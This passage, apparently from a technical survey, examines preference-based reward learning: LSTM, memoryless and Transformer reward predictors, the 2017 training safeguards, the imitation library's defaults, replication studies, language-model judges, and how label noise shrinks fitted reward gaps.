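Kim and colleagues used a sliding window for their main predictor, a Transformer, and so did Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrefMMT*. At each step, they fed the predictor the most recent steps and kept only the last reward it output. This gives the predictor as much history as it had at the end of a training segment.

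The comparisons constrain only the sum of the rewards in a segment, not the last reward. Because an LSTM can count steps, it could in principle give 0 for the first 99 steps of a 100-step segment and the whole score on the last step, and still fit the comparisons perfectly. With a sliding window, the agent would then receive the total for the past 100 steps at every step, so a single good event would raise its reward for 100 steps.

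Warming up means running the LSTM over the steps before the segment, ignoring the rewards it produces there, and keeping the state. Whether this is right depends on what the annotator knew. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. An annotator following those instructions would call two clips of an agent standing at the treasure a tie, even if only one agent has the key. An LSTM with a warmed-up state would learn from such labels that the key does not matter. An empty starting state fits these labels better, but the LSTM can then learn about a key only if the key appears in the same clip as the treasure.

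Warming up makes more sense when the label depends on earlier events, for example because the annotator watched them or because an oracle computed the label from the full history. Another solution is to show people whole episodes, so that every segment starts at the beginning of its episode. At the speed of Kim and colleagues' clips, a 1,000-step episode would take 30 seconds to watch, and each comparison needs two episodes. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and that beyond a certain length, the time people needed grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

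### The 2017 training recipe

Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards to the basic loss. They designed these safeguards for predictors without learned memory, but most can be used unchanged with an LSTM.

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three predictors. They trained each one on as many pairs as the database held, drawn at random with replacement, so some pairs appeared several times and others not at all. With 700 pairs in the database, each draw leaves out about 257 on average, a fraction of 1/e. They held out the same fraction of the data to validate each predictor, which suggests that they used the left-out pairs for this.

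The reward was the average of the three predictors' outputs, each normalised first so that a predictor with rewards ten times as large as the others' would not dominate the average. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. They started with ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and picked those on which the predictors disagreed most, although this made results worse on some tasks.

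Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept most of the method but dropped the ensemble. Choosing pairs by disagreement had worked no better than choosing them at random, and the ensemble slowed down training. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) still uses an ensemble, made of three small memoryless networks.

To limit overfitting, Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights and adjusted the strength of the penalty during training. They divided the validation loss by the training loss and aimed for a ratio of 1.1 to 1.5. If the training loss is 0.40 and the validation loss is 0.70, the ratio is 1.75, which suggests that the network is memorising its training pairs, so the penalty should increase. If the validation loss is 0.42, the ratio is 1.05 and the penalty can be reduced. Ibarz and colleagues changed the penalty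 by 0.1% per training step, so it could double in about 700 steps. With few comparisons, the validation loss is a noisy estimate.

Ties can make the ratio misleading. The loss on a tie cannot fall below 0.693, as Ibarz and colleagues point out, so ties add the same minimum to both losses. Suppose the average loss on decisive labels is 0.2 in training and 0.6 in validation, a ratio of 3. If half of all pairs are ties and the network predicts them perfectly, the overall losses are 0.447 and 0.647. The ratio falls to 1.45, so the rule does not change the penalty.

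Other safeguards included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the assumption that 10% of answers are random. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight. Ibarz and colleagues added noise to the input images and a penalty on the squared rewards, which pulls predictions towards zero.

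The last step is to normalise the reward before the agent receives it. Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they had chosen by experiment, and recalculated the normalisation every 100,000 agent steps. They found the scale important for stable training. With an LSTM, the mean and standard deviation should come from rewards computed with the same kind of starting state as the agent's rewards, because rewards from segments that start with an empty memory may be systematically lower or higher than those from a long run.

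### What a current library does

*imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source library of the same name that includes the 2017 method. Many of the safeguards are available but off by default.

| Element | Christiano and colleagues | Default in imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Three predictors | One; an ensemble is optional |
| Validation data | 1/e of the pairs | None |
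| Penalty on large weights | Adjusted during training | Small and fixed |
| Assumed random answers | 10% | 0% |
| Normalised rewards | Yes | Optional |
| Segment length | 15 to 60 steps | 100 steps |
| Labels kept | Latest 3,000 on Atari | All |

Imitation's code cuts all segments to the same length and discards trajectories that are too short. It also stops with an error if episodes vary in length, unless the user overrides the check. The optional normalisation described in imitation's *Reward Networks* applies when the agent learns from the reward but not when the predictor learns from comparisons. The only built-in source of labels is an oracle, so anyone working with human annotators has to write the code that collects their labels.

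Turning on the adaptive penalty does not quite reproduce the original rule. The library compares the validation loss with the training loss, but the training code gives it totals over all batches instead of averages. With 1/e of the pairs held out, the validation set is about 0.58 times the size of the training set, so equal average losses would produce a ratio of about 0.58. A user who enters the range 1.1 to 1.5 would therefore allow an average validation loss of roughly 1.9 to 2.6 times the average training loss.

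Combining the penalty with an ensemble causes another problem. The code draws each predictor's pairs with replacement before it splits them into training and validation sets, so copies of the same pair can end up in both. If 1/e of the drawn pairs were held out for validation, about 47% of them would also be in the training set. The validation loss would then be too low, and the penalty too weak.

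The library does not include an LSTM reward network. A user can add one, but the library calls the reward network in two ways. When the reward is being fitted, the network receives the steps of one segment in order. When the agent is learning, the network typically receives one step from each of several environments running in parallel. An LSTM that treats every batch as a sequence would work during fitting, but during agent training it would read steps from unrelated episodes as a single trajectory, possibly without causing an error. To avoid this, the LSTM needs a separate memory for each environment and has to reset that memory when the environment's episode ends.

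### An agent that cannot see the memory

The agent needs access to the memory behind its reward, as a small example shows. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with the key at one end and the treasure at the other. An agent that knows whether it has the key needs three moves: to the key, back to the middle and on to the treasure.

An agent that sees only its location has to follow the same rule in the middle of the corridor before and after it fetches the key. It reaches the treasure without the key if it always turns towards the treasure, and never reaches the treasure if it always turns towards the key. Choosing at random works better. If it turns towards the key with a probability of 0.9 and stays at the treasure once it gets there, it will have the key in 90% of episodes, but it will make nine trips to the key on average.

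The rewards also look inconsistent to this agent. At the treasure, it receives 1 per step in some episodes and 0 in others, and nothing it can observe explains the difference. An algorithm that estimates the value of each location can only learn an average of the two.

Early and colleagues placed a program between the agent and the environment. It ran the LSTM, calculated the reward and added the two numbers of the LSTM's hidden state to the agent's observation. This increased the observation from two numbers to four in the square and from eight to ten in Lunar Lander. The reinforcement learning algorithms did not have to change.

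But the hidden state is not always enough. In the one-cell LSTM described earlier, the output gate opens only at the treasure, so the hidden state is close to zero throughout the corridor and only the cell state shows whether the agent has the key. An agent that received the hidden state alone would still lack the information to choose which way to turn. The LSTM's next output depends on both vectors, so it is safer to give the agent both.

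An ensemble makes the agent's observation larger. Three LSTMs trained separately will store information in different ways, so averaging their hidden states would be meaningless, and the observation has to include all of them. With 64 units each, the three LSTMs add 192 numbers to the observation, or 384 with the cell states.

Refitting the predictor during training creates another difficulty, because a number that used to mean "has the key" may mean something else after an update, and the agent then has to relearn what it means. Early and colleagues did not face this because they finished training the LSTM before they trained the agent.

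Stored rewards also go out of date when the predictor is retrained. Many agents learn repeatedly from a buffer of past steps, and Ibarz and colleagues recalculated the rewards each time they drew a batch of 32 steps from it. A memoryless predictor needs 32 evaluations per batch, but an LSTM has to run from the start of each episode to recover the right state. For steps drawn at random from 500-step episodes, this takes about 8,000 LSTM steps per batch. The buffer also has to keep whole episodes in order.

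Kim and colleagues tried a much smaller addition, the predicted reward from the previous step. This is a single number however large the LSTM is, but it gives information about the LSTM's memory only if the last reward depended on that memory. In the corridor example, the previous reward is 0 before the agent fetches the key and still 0 on the way back, so it does not help the agent when it has to choose.

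In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, the agents had no information about the predictor's memory. Giving agents the previous reward lowered the average score of those trained with the LSTM from 24.3 to 20.0 on four maze tasks and from 71.0 to 51.9 on four walking and hopping tasks. On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Scores fell on five of the eight tasks, rose on two and stayed at zero on one. Agents trained with the Transformer also did worse on average. The researchers suspect the cause is the learning algorithm, whose settings had been chosen for agents without any history. They did not test whether giving agents the hidden state would have worked better.

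A longer history of rewards contains more information than the latest reward alone. *Reward as Observation* (2026) trained agents that received only past rewards and actions, with an LSTM inside the agent to remember them. In theory, a fixed number of past steps is enough, but that number depends on the environment and is not known in advance. Even with the LSTM, the agents needed guidance from an expert policy that received the full observations. An agent that also observes its surroundings has an easier task, but if it relies on its own memory, it still has to learn by trial and error what the reward predictor has already learned to store.

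## LSTM predictors compared with memoryless networks and Transformers

Early and colleagues designed their tasks so that a predictor without memory would fail. In the usual robot benchmarks, by contrast, the built-in rewards depend on things like the robot's position and speed, so history matters mainly if the people who judge the clips take it into account. Kim and colleagues trained three predictors on the same human labels for 12 of these benchmark tasks. The resulting agents scored an average of 51.8 with the memoryless predictor, 54.7 with the LSTM and 69.2 with the Transformer.

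### Three predictors, one set of labels

The researchers compared 100 to 1,000 pairs per task, which took at most two hours per task. They could also choose a neutral option, which the loss treats as a tie. The agents then learned offline from a fixed set of recorded steps, with rewards assigned by the predictor. Offline algorithms keep an agent close to the recorded behaviour, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

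In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal. Hopper and Walker are simulated robots, the first with one leg and the second with two, that have to move forward. In the last four tasks, a robot arm has to lift a cube or put a can in a bin. The arm scores are percentage success rates. The other scores are again on the scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Each figure is an average of eight runs. The "true reward" column is for agents trained on the benchmark's own reward.

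| Task and recorded data | Labels | True reward | Memoryless | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, chosen goals | 100 | 73.9 | 31.1 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| Medium maze, random goals | 100 | 68.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 65.3 |
| Large maze, chosen goals | 1,000 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 14.1 | 42.4 |
| Large maze, random goals | 1,000 | 44.4 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| Hopper, half-trained agent | 500 | 83.1 | 11.6 | 57.9 | 84.5 |
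| Hopper, partly expert | 100 | 73.6 | 57.8 | 38.6 | 69.0 |
| Walker, half-trained agent | 500 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 71.3 |
| Walker, partly expert | 100 | 107.8 | 108.3 | 110.4 | 110.1 |
| Lift cube, one skilled operator | 100 | 96.8 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Lift cube, six operators | 500 | 86.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Move can, one skilled operator | 100 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 69.7 |
| Move can, six operators | 500 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 30.5 | 50.5 |

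The LSTM did better than the memoryless network on six tasks and worse on the other six. Its slightly higher average comes from two large wins, on the first maze and on Hopper with data from a half-trained agent. Its scores on that Hopper task varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 points. The Transformer had the best score on nine of the twelve tasks. It still led when the agents also received the previous predicted reward, averaging 37.79 on the mazes against 19.96 for the LSTM.

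The results differed with oracle labels, which are computed from the benchmark reward. With these labels, the LSTM was the best of the three on Hopper and Walker, averaging 85.6 against 80.1 for the Transformer and 79.6 for the memoryless network. In the mazes, the LSTM averaged 39.0 with oracle labels and 24.3 with human ones, while the Transformer averaged about 50 with both. Kim and colleagues found that human and oracle labels often differed. In one pair, the oracle label favored the robot that was closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, and the person chose the other one.

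The double backflip most clearly needed memory, since its reward depends on how many times the robot has already turned. A Hopper agent learned it from 300 human comparisons when the Transformer predicted the reward, but failed to learn it with a memoryless predictor. Kim and colleagues did not include the LSTM in this experiment.

### How the Transformer weights each step

A Transformer uses attention, which lets the calculation for one step draw directly on any other step it is allowed to see. In Kim and colleagues' predictor, the reward r̂_t for step t draws only on steps 1 to t. A further attention layer looks at the whole segment and gives each step a weight w_t. The segment's score is

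S = Σ w_t r̂_t,

where the weights are positive and add up to one. The score then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as before.

The weights make the gradient larger for some steps than for others. The gradient for the reward at step t of the first segment is now w_t(P − μ₁) instead of P − μ₁. If the robot falls over at one step of a 100-step clip and that step has a weight of 0.4, the other 99 steps share the remaining 0.6, or about 0.006 each. The gradient for the fall is then 66 times as large as for an average other step. In the examples that Kim and colleagues plotted, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. An LSTM with an ordinary sum can also learn to give such a step a large reward, but the gradient is the same for the reward at every step in the segment.

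The drawback is that the agent receives r̂_t without the weight. A step with a weight near zero hardly affects the fitted score, so the comparisons barely constrain its predicted reward, but the agent still collects that reward in full. Training can correct the reward only if similar steps have larger weights in other clips.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this weighting as one of several alternatives to the equal sum. Another takes its weights from a Transformer trained to predict what happens next in the environment. A third drops the sum of rewards and assumes that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available.

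Kim and colleagues used the ordinary sum for the LSTM, so their experiment changed both the network and the scoring formula. Testing an LSTM with learned weights, or a Transformer without them, would have helped separate their effects. Zhao and colleagues later tested something close to a Transformer without learned weights. Their predictor, PrefMMT, processes states and actions in separate Transformers, combines them in another and adds up the step rewards without explicit weights. It averaged 56.4 in the mazes, compared with 41.1 for Kim and colleagues' design. Two versions of PrefMMT, each missing one stage, still averaged about 38, while the LSTM averaged 9.4. Explicit weights therefore don't seem necessary for a Transformer to do well, although attention inside the network can have a similar effect.

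### Repeating the comparison

Two other groups reused Kim and colleagues' human labels, and their results make the ranking of the LSTM and the memoryless network look much less certain.

Hejna and Sadigh (*Inverse Preference Learning*, 2023) rebuilt the memoryless predictor for the Hopper, Walker and arm tasks, tuned it carefully and trained it on shorter pieces cut from the labelled segments. On Hopper with data from a half-trained agent, the average score rose from 11.6 to 70.2 but still varied widely across their five runs. Zhao and colleagues trained all three predictors from scratch on 100 labels per task, also with five runs. They took the maze, Hopper and Walker labels from Kim and colleagues and collected new ones for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks.

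| Average over four tasks | Who ran it | Memoryless | LSTM | Kim and colleagues' Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Kim and colleagues | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Mazes | Zhao and colleagues | 17.3 | 9.4 | 41.1 |
| Hopper and Walker | Kim and colleagues | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Hopper and Walker | Hejna and Sadigh | 87.8 | – | – |
| Hopper and Walker | Zhao and colleagues | 69.5 | 66.9 | 83.0 |
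| Cube and can | Kim and colleagues | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Cube and can | Hejna and Sadigh | 79.7 | – | – |
| Meta-World | Zhao and colleagues | 63.3 | 62.4 | 62.3 |

The retuned memoryless network has a higher average than either sequence model on both groups of tasks where Hejna and Sadigh tested it. They did not retune the LSTM or the Transformer, so this comparison isn't fair either, but a poorly tuned baseline could explain the LSTM's apparent advantage. Tuning probably mattered more than cutting the clips into shorter pieces. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the cutting from their own method, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward network, its score on the same Hopper task fell by only three points. They consider cutting unsuitable for predictors with memory. A label may depend on an event at the start of the clip, and cutting off the start would remove that event.

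The medium maze with chosen goals allows the most direct check, because Kim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both trained on 100 human labels for it. The LSTM's score fell from 62.9 in the earlier experiment to 15.4 in the later one, while the memoryless network's rose from 31.1 to 48.8, overtaking the LSTM's. The Transformer's score changed little, from 70.1 to 67.1. Differences this large between two versions of the same design exceed most of the gaps between designs.

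Zhao and colleagues attribute the LSTM's poor results to a limited ability to capture long-range dependencies. That may be part of the reason, but the LSTMs of Early and colleagues linked events across trajectories of 100 steps when trained on thousands of return labels. Too few labels or unsuitable settings would explain the poor results about as well.

The Meta-World scores do not help rank the predictors. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 62.6, almost the same as agents trained on any of the three learned rewards, so something other than the reward was probably limiting their performance.

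The Transformer's lead in the mazes is better supported because it is large in both experiments. However, Hejna and Sadigh did not test the mazes, and none of these studies gave the LSTM the kind of tuning that improved the memoryless network's results on Hopper. The experiments are therefore better evidence about particular implementations than about recurrent networks in general.

### An LSTM that reads images

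An LSTM may also help when the input is camera images, because a single image may not show how fast something is moving or what happened a moment earlier. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) uses one in a maze where the agent sees images instead of coordinates. The LSTM reads a sequence of images, and an ordinary network turns its final output into a reward.

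Their method also trains a model to predict the next images from the agent's actions. Before acting, the agent tries many sequences of actions inside this model. It keeps those with the highest predicted reward, generates variations on them and repeats the process, then carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. The discarded sequences also give the annotator varied pairs to compare without further movement in the real environment.

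With 1,000 comparisons, the agent reached the goal in 25% of 16 test runs. This rose to 68.8% when the predictor was first trained on ten imperfect demonstrations. PEBBLE, an established model-free method, never reached the goal, even with more practice. Both methods used the same LSTM design for the reward, so the difference is not evidence for the LSTM. Liu and colleagues also did not test a predictor that sees only one image, and the underlying reward was itself memoryless. All labels came from an error-free oracle that skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards.

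### Ratings and comparisons of translations

A recurrent predictor had learned from human judgements of text several years earlier. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected judgements of 800 machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated individual translations from 1 to 5. In another task, 14 students compared the same translations in 400 pairs, choosing the better one or stating no preference.

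Christiano and colleagues found that consistent comparisons were much easier to give than consistent scores. The translation study found a smaller difference. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between people, after adjusting for each person's use of the scale | 0.28 | – |
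| Agreement of people with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of the predicted reward with translation errors | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Translation quality after training (BLEU; 27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

People repeated their own answers more reliably in the comparison task, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. They found comparisons slightly easier on average and struggled most when two translations were similar or similarly bad.

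The reward estimator contains two bidirectional LSTMs, one for the German sentence and one for the English. A bidirectional LSTM reads its input both forwards and backwards, so its output at each word depends on the whole sentence. A convolutional layer then detects patterns across 2 to 15 neighbouring word pieces, and a final layer produces one score for the translation. This works for finished sentences, but not for a robot that needs a reward at every step, because the backward reading can't start until the episode ends.

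Human judgements made up only a small part of the training data. To prevent overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 translations with automatic scores and drew about 80% of each training batch from them.

The estimator trained on ratings tracked translation errors better than the one trained on comparisons (a good reward should have a strongly negative correlation with errors). It also improved the translation system more, raising its BLEU score, which measures quality by comparing a translation with a human reference, by 1.1 points. This is modest next to the gain of up to 7 points from training on reference translations, but those cost much more to produce.

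Label reliability, which Kreutzer and colleagues stress as the reason for good results, can't fully explain the gap between ratings and comparisons. When they replaced the human answers with simulated ones, which contain no human inconsistency, the gap was even larger, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.13. A comparison also shows only which translation is better, while a rating gives some indication of how good each one is.

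### Newer networks and language-model judges

State-space models such as Mamba-2 are newer recurrent alternatives to the LSTM. They also carry a fixed-size summary from step to step, but their method of updating it lets a computer process many steps of a training sequence in parallel. *RLBenchNet* (2025) compared several architectures on reinforcement learning tasks. Mamba-2 performed about as well as LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with a reported 5.3-fold gain in training speed. It needed about an eighth of the memory of Transformer-XL, a Transformer for long sequences. *RLBenchNet* recommends trying Mamba-2 first when a task requires some memory, then an LSTM or GRU, and Transformers only when the task requires extensive memory.

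Those networks were policies, which learn from a very large number of steps. A reward predictor may have only 100 comparisons, so the ranking could be different. Recent work on reward predictors has used other designs. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses a Transformer that takes a set of comparisons as part of its input and estimates the reward for a new state and action, so it can adapt to a new task's preferences without retraining. *PrefO2O*, from October 2026, still uses a memoryless reward and an equal sum.

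Language models do most of the judging for agents that operate computers or call software tools. These agents' trajectories consist of text, program output and screenshots. A small LSTM would have to learn what all of these mean from the comparisons, whereas a pretrained model has already learned much of it.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that can read both text and images on judging 1,019 computer-use trajectories of up to 100 steps, which people had labelled as successes or failures. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. On 284 difficult trajectories it scored 69.7%, no better than a judge that always answers "failure", because about 70% of them were failures. The most common error was accepting an unfinished task as complete. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing the screenshots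 made little difference. This suggests that judges rely heavily on the agent's own account.

Cost is another limitation. One pass over the full set with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents per verdict, and training an agent can require millions of verdicts. Sun and colleagues therefore trained open reward models that are 30 to 60 times cheaper to run than the leading judges. The larger one, with 35 billion parameters, scored 85.6% on the full set and 62.7% on the difficult one.

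The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is closer to the comparisons in this field because it consists of pairs, so guessing would give 50%. The best language-model judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%, and the best scalar reward model, which gives each trajectory a single number, averaged 69.21%. Accuracy fell sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens (word pieces), where several judges did worse than guessing. Judges that read both trajectories at once lost the most accuracy, probably because this doubles the input length.

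### When an LSTM is still a sensible choice

An LSTM is still a reasonable choice when the input is a short list of sensor readings, the reward depends on earlier events, and the agent needs a reward at every step. Language-model judges are a poor fit for this because they usually give one verdict on a whole trajectory, and joint angles are not the kind of data they handle best.

An LSTM that carries its memory forward also takes less computation to run than a Transformer with a 100-step sliding window, which could matter on a robot's own processor. The difference matters less in simulation, where Kim and colleagues' Transformer learned from 1,000 maze labels in under ten minutes on a single graphics card, and training the agent took about an hour.

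The first model to try is a well-tuned memoryless network, if necessary with a few past observations or an extra input for the relevant event. If that fails because the reward depends on history, an LSTM, a state-space model and a small Transformer are worth trying on the same labels, with the same scoring formula and equal tuning effort. Each also needs several training runs, because a single run of Kim and colleagues' LSTM on Hopper could have made it look either excellent or useless.

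## How label errors change the fitted reward

Any reward predictor trained on human comparisons learns from some wrong answers, because a person may press the wrong key, lose concentration or misjudge a clip. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) puts realistic error rates at 5 to 38% and cites work in which labellers disagreed about 25% of the time. Disagreement is higher than the error rate because one mistake is enough to make two people disagree. If two labellers err independently and equally often, an error rate of 15% would produce about 25% disagreement. Some of the observed disagreement may also come from differences in taste.

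### How random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose that accidents flip a share e of the decisive labels, whatever the segments contain. If P is the true probability of preferring the first segment, the flawed data will favour it with probability

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e.

The first term covers correct labels for the first segment, and the second covers labels meant for the other segment but flipped by accident. A predictor that doesn't account for flips fits the gap ln(P′ / (1 − P′)). With e = 0.1 and a true gap of 4, P is 0.982 and P′ is 0.886, so the fitted gap is 2.05.

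| True gap | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the better segment of each pair still wins on average, and a larger true reward gap still produces a larger fitted gap, but large gaps shrink the most. At a 10% flip rate, a very small gap keeps 80% of its size, a gap of 4 keeps 51%, and no fitted gap can exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

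This can change what an agent does even though the order is right. Suppose a fall costs a robot 4 points and a good step earns 0.5, so eight good steps make up for one fall. If the comparisons only pair each event with an uneventful clip, the fitted reward will be −2.05 for the fall and +0.40 for the good step. Six good steps would then outweigh a fall. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because the two values have shrunk by different factors.

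Comparisons between other combinations of events partly counteract this, since no single set of rewards can match all the shrunken gaps. Segments with true totals of 0, 2 and 4 would need a gap of 1.42 between each neighboring pair and 2.05 between the lowest and highest, but the two smaller gaps add up to 2.83. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the fitted gaps are about 1.2 between neighbors and 2.4 between the lowest and highest.

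### When each pair has only one label

All of these figures are averages over many answers, but an annotator usually sees each pair only once. Each pair's label is therefore either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and nothing in that pair shows whether the label is wrong. With 10% flips, about 50 of 500 labels are wrong. An LSTM with 20,000 parameters may be able to fit all 500, in which case it would learn to reward whatever happened to distinguish the worse clip in those 50 pairs.

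The loss responds more strongly to labels that contradict the predictor than to labels that agree with it. At a score gap of 4, a label that agrees has a gradient of 0.018, and one that contradicts has a gradient of 0.982, which is 55 times as large. In general the ratio is exp(Δ), where Δ is the score gap, so it grows rapidly with the gap. Rajaram and colleagues identify this ratio as the way a mislabelled pair corrupts the reward.

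More labels help, but the number needed rises quickly with the error rate. For two segments with nearly equal reward, reaching a given precision takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels at error rate e, even if e is known. This factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. For a pair with a true reward gap of 4, a 10% error rate already raises the number of labels needed about ninefold.

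With enough data, a fit can tolerate many label errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The accompanying theory predicts that the trend needs more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy, and a robot experiment with a few hundred comparisons has far fewer than this study used.

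Held-out labels contain errors too. If 10% of them are flipped, a predictor that always identified the better segment would still disagree with one label in ten. But validation can reveal memorised flips, because memorising a flipped training label doesn't help the predictor on new pairs. The validation loss will rise while the training loss falls, and the adaptive penalty described earlier responds to this divergence.

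### Assuming that some answers are random

The Bradley–Terry model implies that errors become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people have a constant chance of error that does not disappear even for very unequal clips. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers are coin flips and replaced P in the loss with

Q = 0.9P + 0.05.

A coin flip is right half the time, so this corresponds to e = 0.05 in the earlier formula. Q always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so one wrong label can add at most −ln 0.05 = 3.0 to the loss. The table shows what happens when a label contradicts the predictor.

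| Predicted gap | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Ordinary gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 2.72 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With the ordinary loss, the more confident the predictor is, the larger the effect of a label that contradicts it. With the correction, a label that contradicts a very confident prediction has almost no effect, on the assumption that the label is probably an accident. This assumption is good only if the predictor's confidence is justified. If the predictor is very confident in a wrong prediction, correct labels will hardly change it.

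The assumed error rate also matters. If accidents flip 10% of labels, the fitted gap for a true gap of 4 is 2.05 without the correction and only 2.56 with it. If more than 95% of people agree about a pair, the assumed rate is too high for that pair, so Q can't reach the observed frequency and training keeps widening the fitted gap.

Another correction adjusts the loss instead of the probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward predictor, but the formula works for any loss:

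L_robust = [(1 − e) · L(label) − e · L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2e).

At a gap of 4 and e = 0.1, the corrected loss is −0.48 for an agreeing label and 4.52 for a contradictory one. If the predictor is right and every error is a flip, nine labels in ten agree, so the average is 0.018, exactly the ordinary loss on a clean label. The correction is therefore unbiased. But it raises the loss on each contradictory label and relies on many labels for the errors to average out. The loss on an agreeing label also falls without limit as the gap widens, which pushes a flexible network to become ever more confident about pairs it has seen once. With few comparisons, the cap used by Christiano and colleagues looks safer.

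Both corrections assume that errors are equally likely in either direction, but a bored annotator might favour the left-hand clip. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, asymmetric errors are equivalent to symmetric ones for a score that changes sign when the two options are swapped, as the score gap does. Randomising which clip appears on the left helps keep the annotator's habit from consistently favouring one kind of behaviour.

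### Swapped labels and the LSTM

Early and colleagues tested how label errors affect their LSTMs on the four tasks in the square. The labels were computed returns, so there were no preferences to flip. Instead, the researchers swapped returns between trajectories, which keeps the distribution of labels the same, and raised the share of swapped labels from zero to one half.

The skip-connection LSTM remained the most accurate network in most cases. At least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it was as bad as the memoryless network trained on clean labels. The only exception was the step-reward error on Timer, where the mixture of positive and negative rewards made the effect of noise hard to predict.

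That result is encouraging, but the memoryless network is a weak baseline. Its return error on Key is 7.764, which is 20 times the LSTM's error with clean labels, so the LSTM could have lost much of its accuracy well before its error reached that level. The LSTM also had thousands of labelled trajectories to average over, and each condition had only three runs.

Swapped returns also distort the fitted reward differently from flipped comparisons. If a share n of trajectories receive another trajectory's label, the best prediction for a true return G becomes (1 − n)G + nM, where M is the average return. With 30% swapped and an average of 30, a return of 90 is predicted as 72. Every difference between returns shrinks by the same 30%, so the differences keep their relative sizes, whereas flipped comparisons compress large gaps most. The 30% threshold therefore can't be applied to human comparisons,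 which Early and colleagues did not test.

### Simulated annotators who make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around several kinds of imperfect annotator. A program computes each answer from the true reward, and most of the annotators differ from a perfect one in a single respect:

- The stochastic annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, so close calls often go the wrong way.
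- The myopic annotator gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts for 10% less than the one after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the weight.
- The mistaken annotator knows the right answer but gives the wrong one 10% of the time.

Other settings produce ties and skipped pairs. One formula covers the first two annotators:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(D₁ − D₂))), where D = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t.

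Here H is the number of steps in the segment, β controls how reliably the annotator picks the better segment, and each step back from the end multiplies the reward's weight by γ. The stochastic annotator has β = 1 and γ = 1. The myopic annotator has γ = 0.9 and infinite β, so it always picks the segment with the higher weighted sum of rewards.

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods used memoryless predictors. They learned fairly efficiently from correct labels but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken annotators.

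The result for the stochastic annotator is more surprising, because this annotator errs in exactly the way the loss assumes. Skalse and colleagues showed that such errors are even informative when data are unlimited. With a limited number of answers, the errors make the predictor worse even though its model of the annotator is correct, so the harm must come from chance variation in the labels.

Label smoothing, which replaces a label of (1, 0) with something like (0.95, 0.05), did not help. It limits overconfidence because training stops widening the gap once P reaches 0.95, but it does little to reduce the effect of a wrong label on a pair with a large gap. At a gap of 4, smoothing lowers the gradient from such a label only from 0.98 to 0.93, whereas the correction for random answers lowers it to 0.24.

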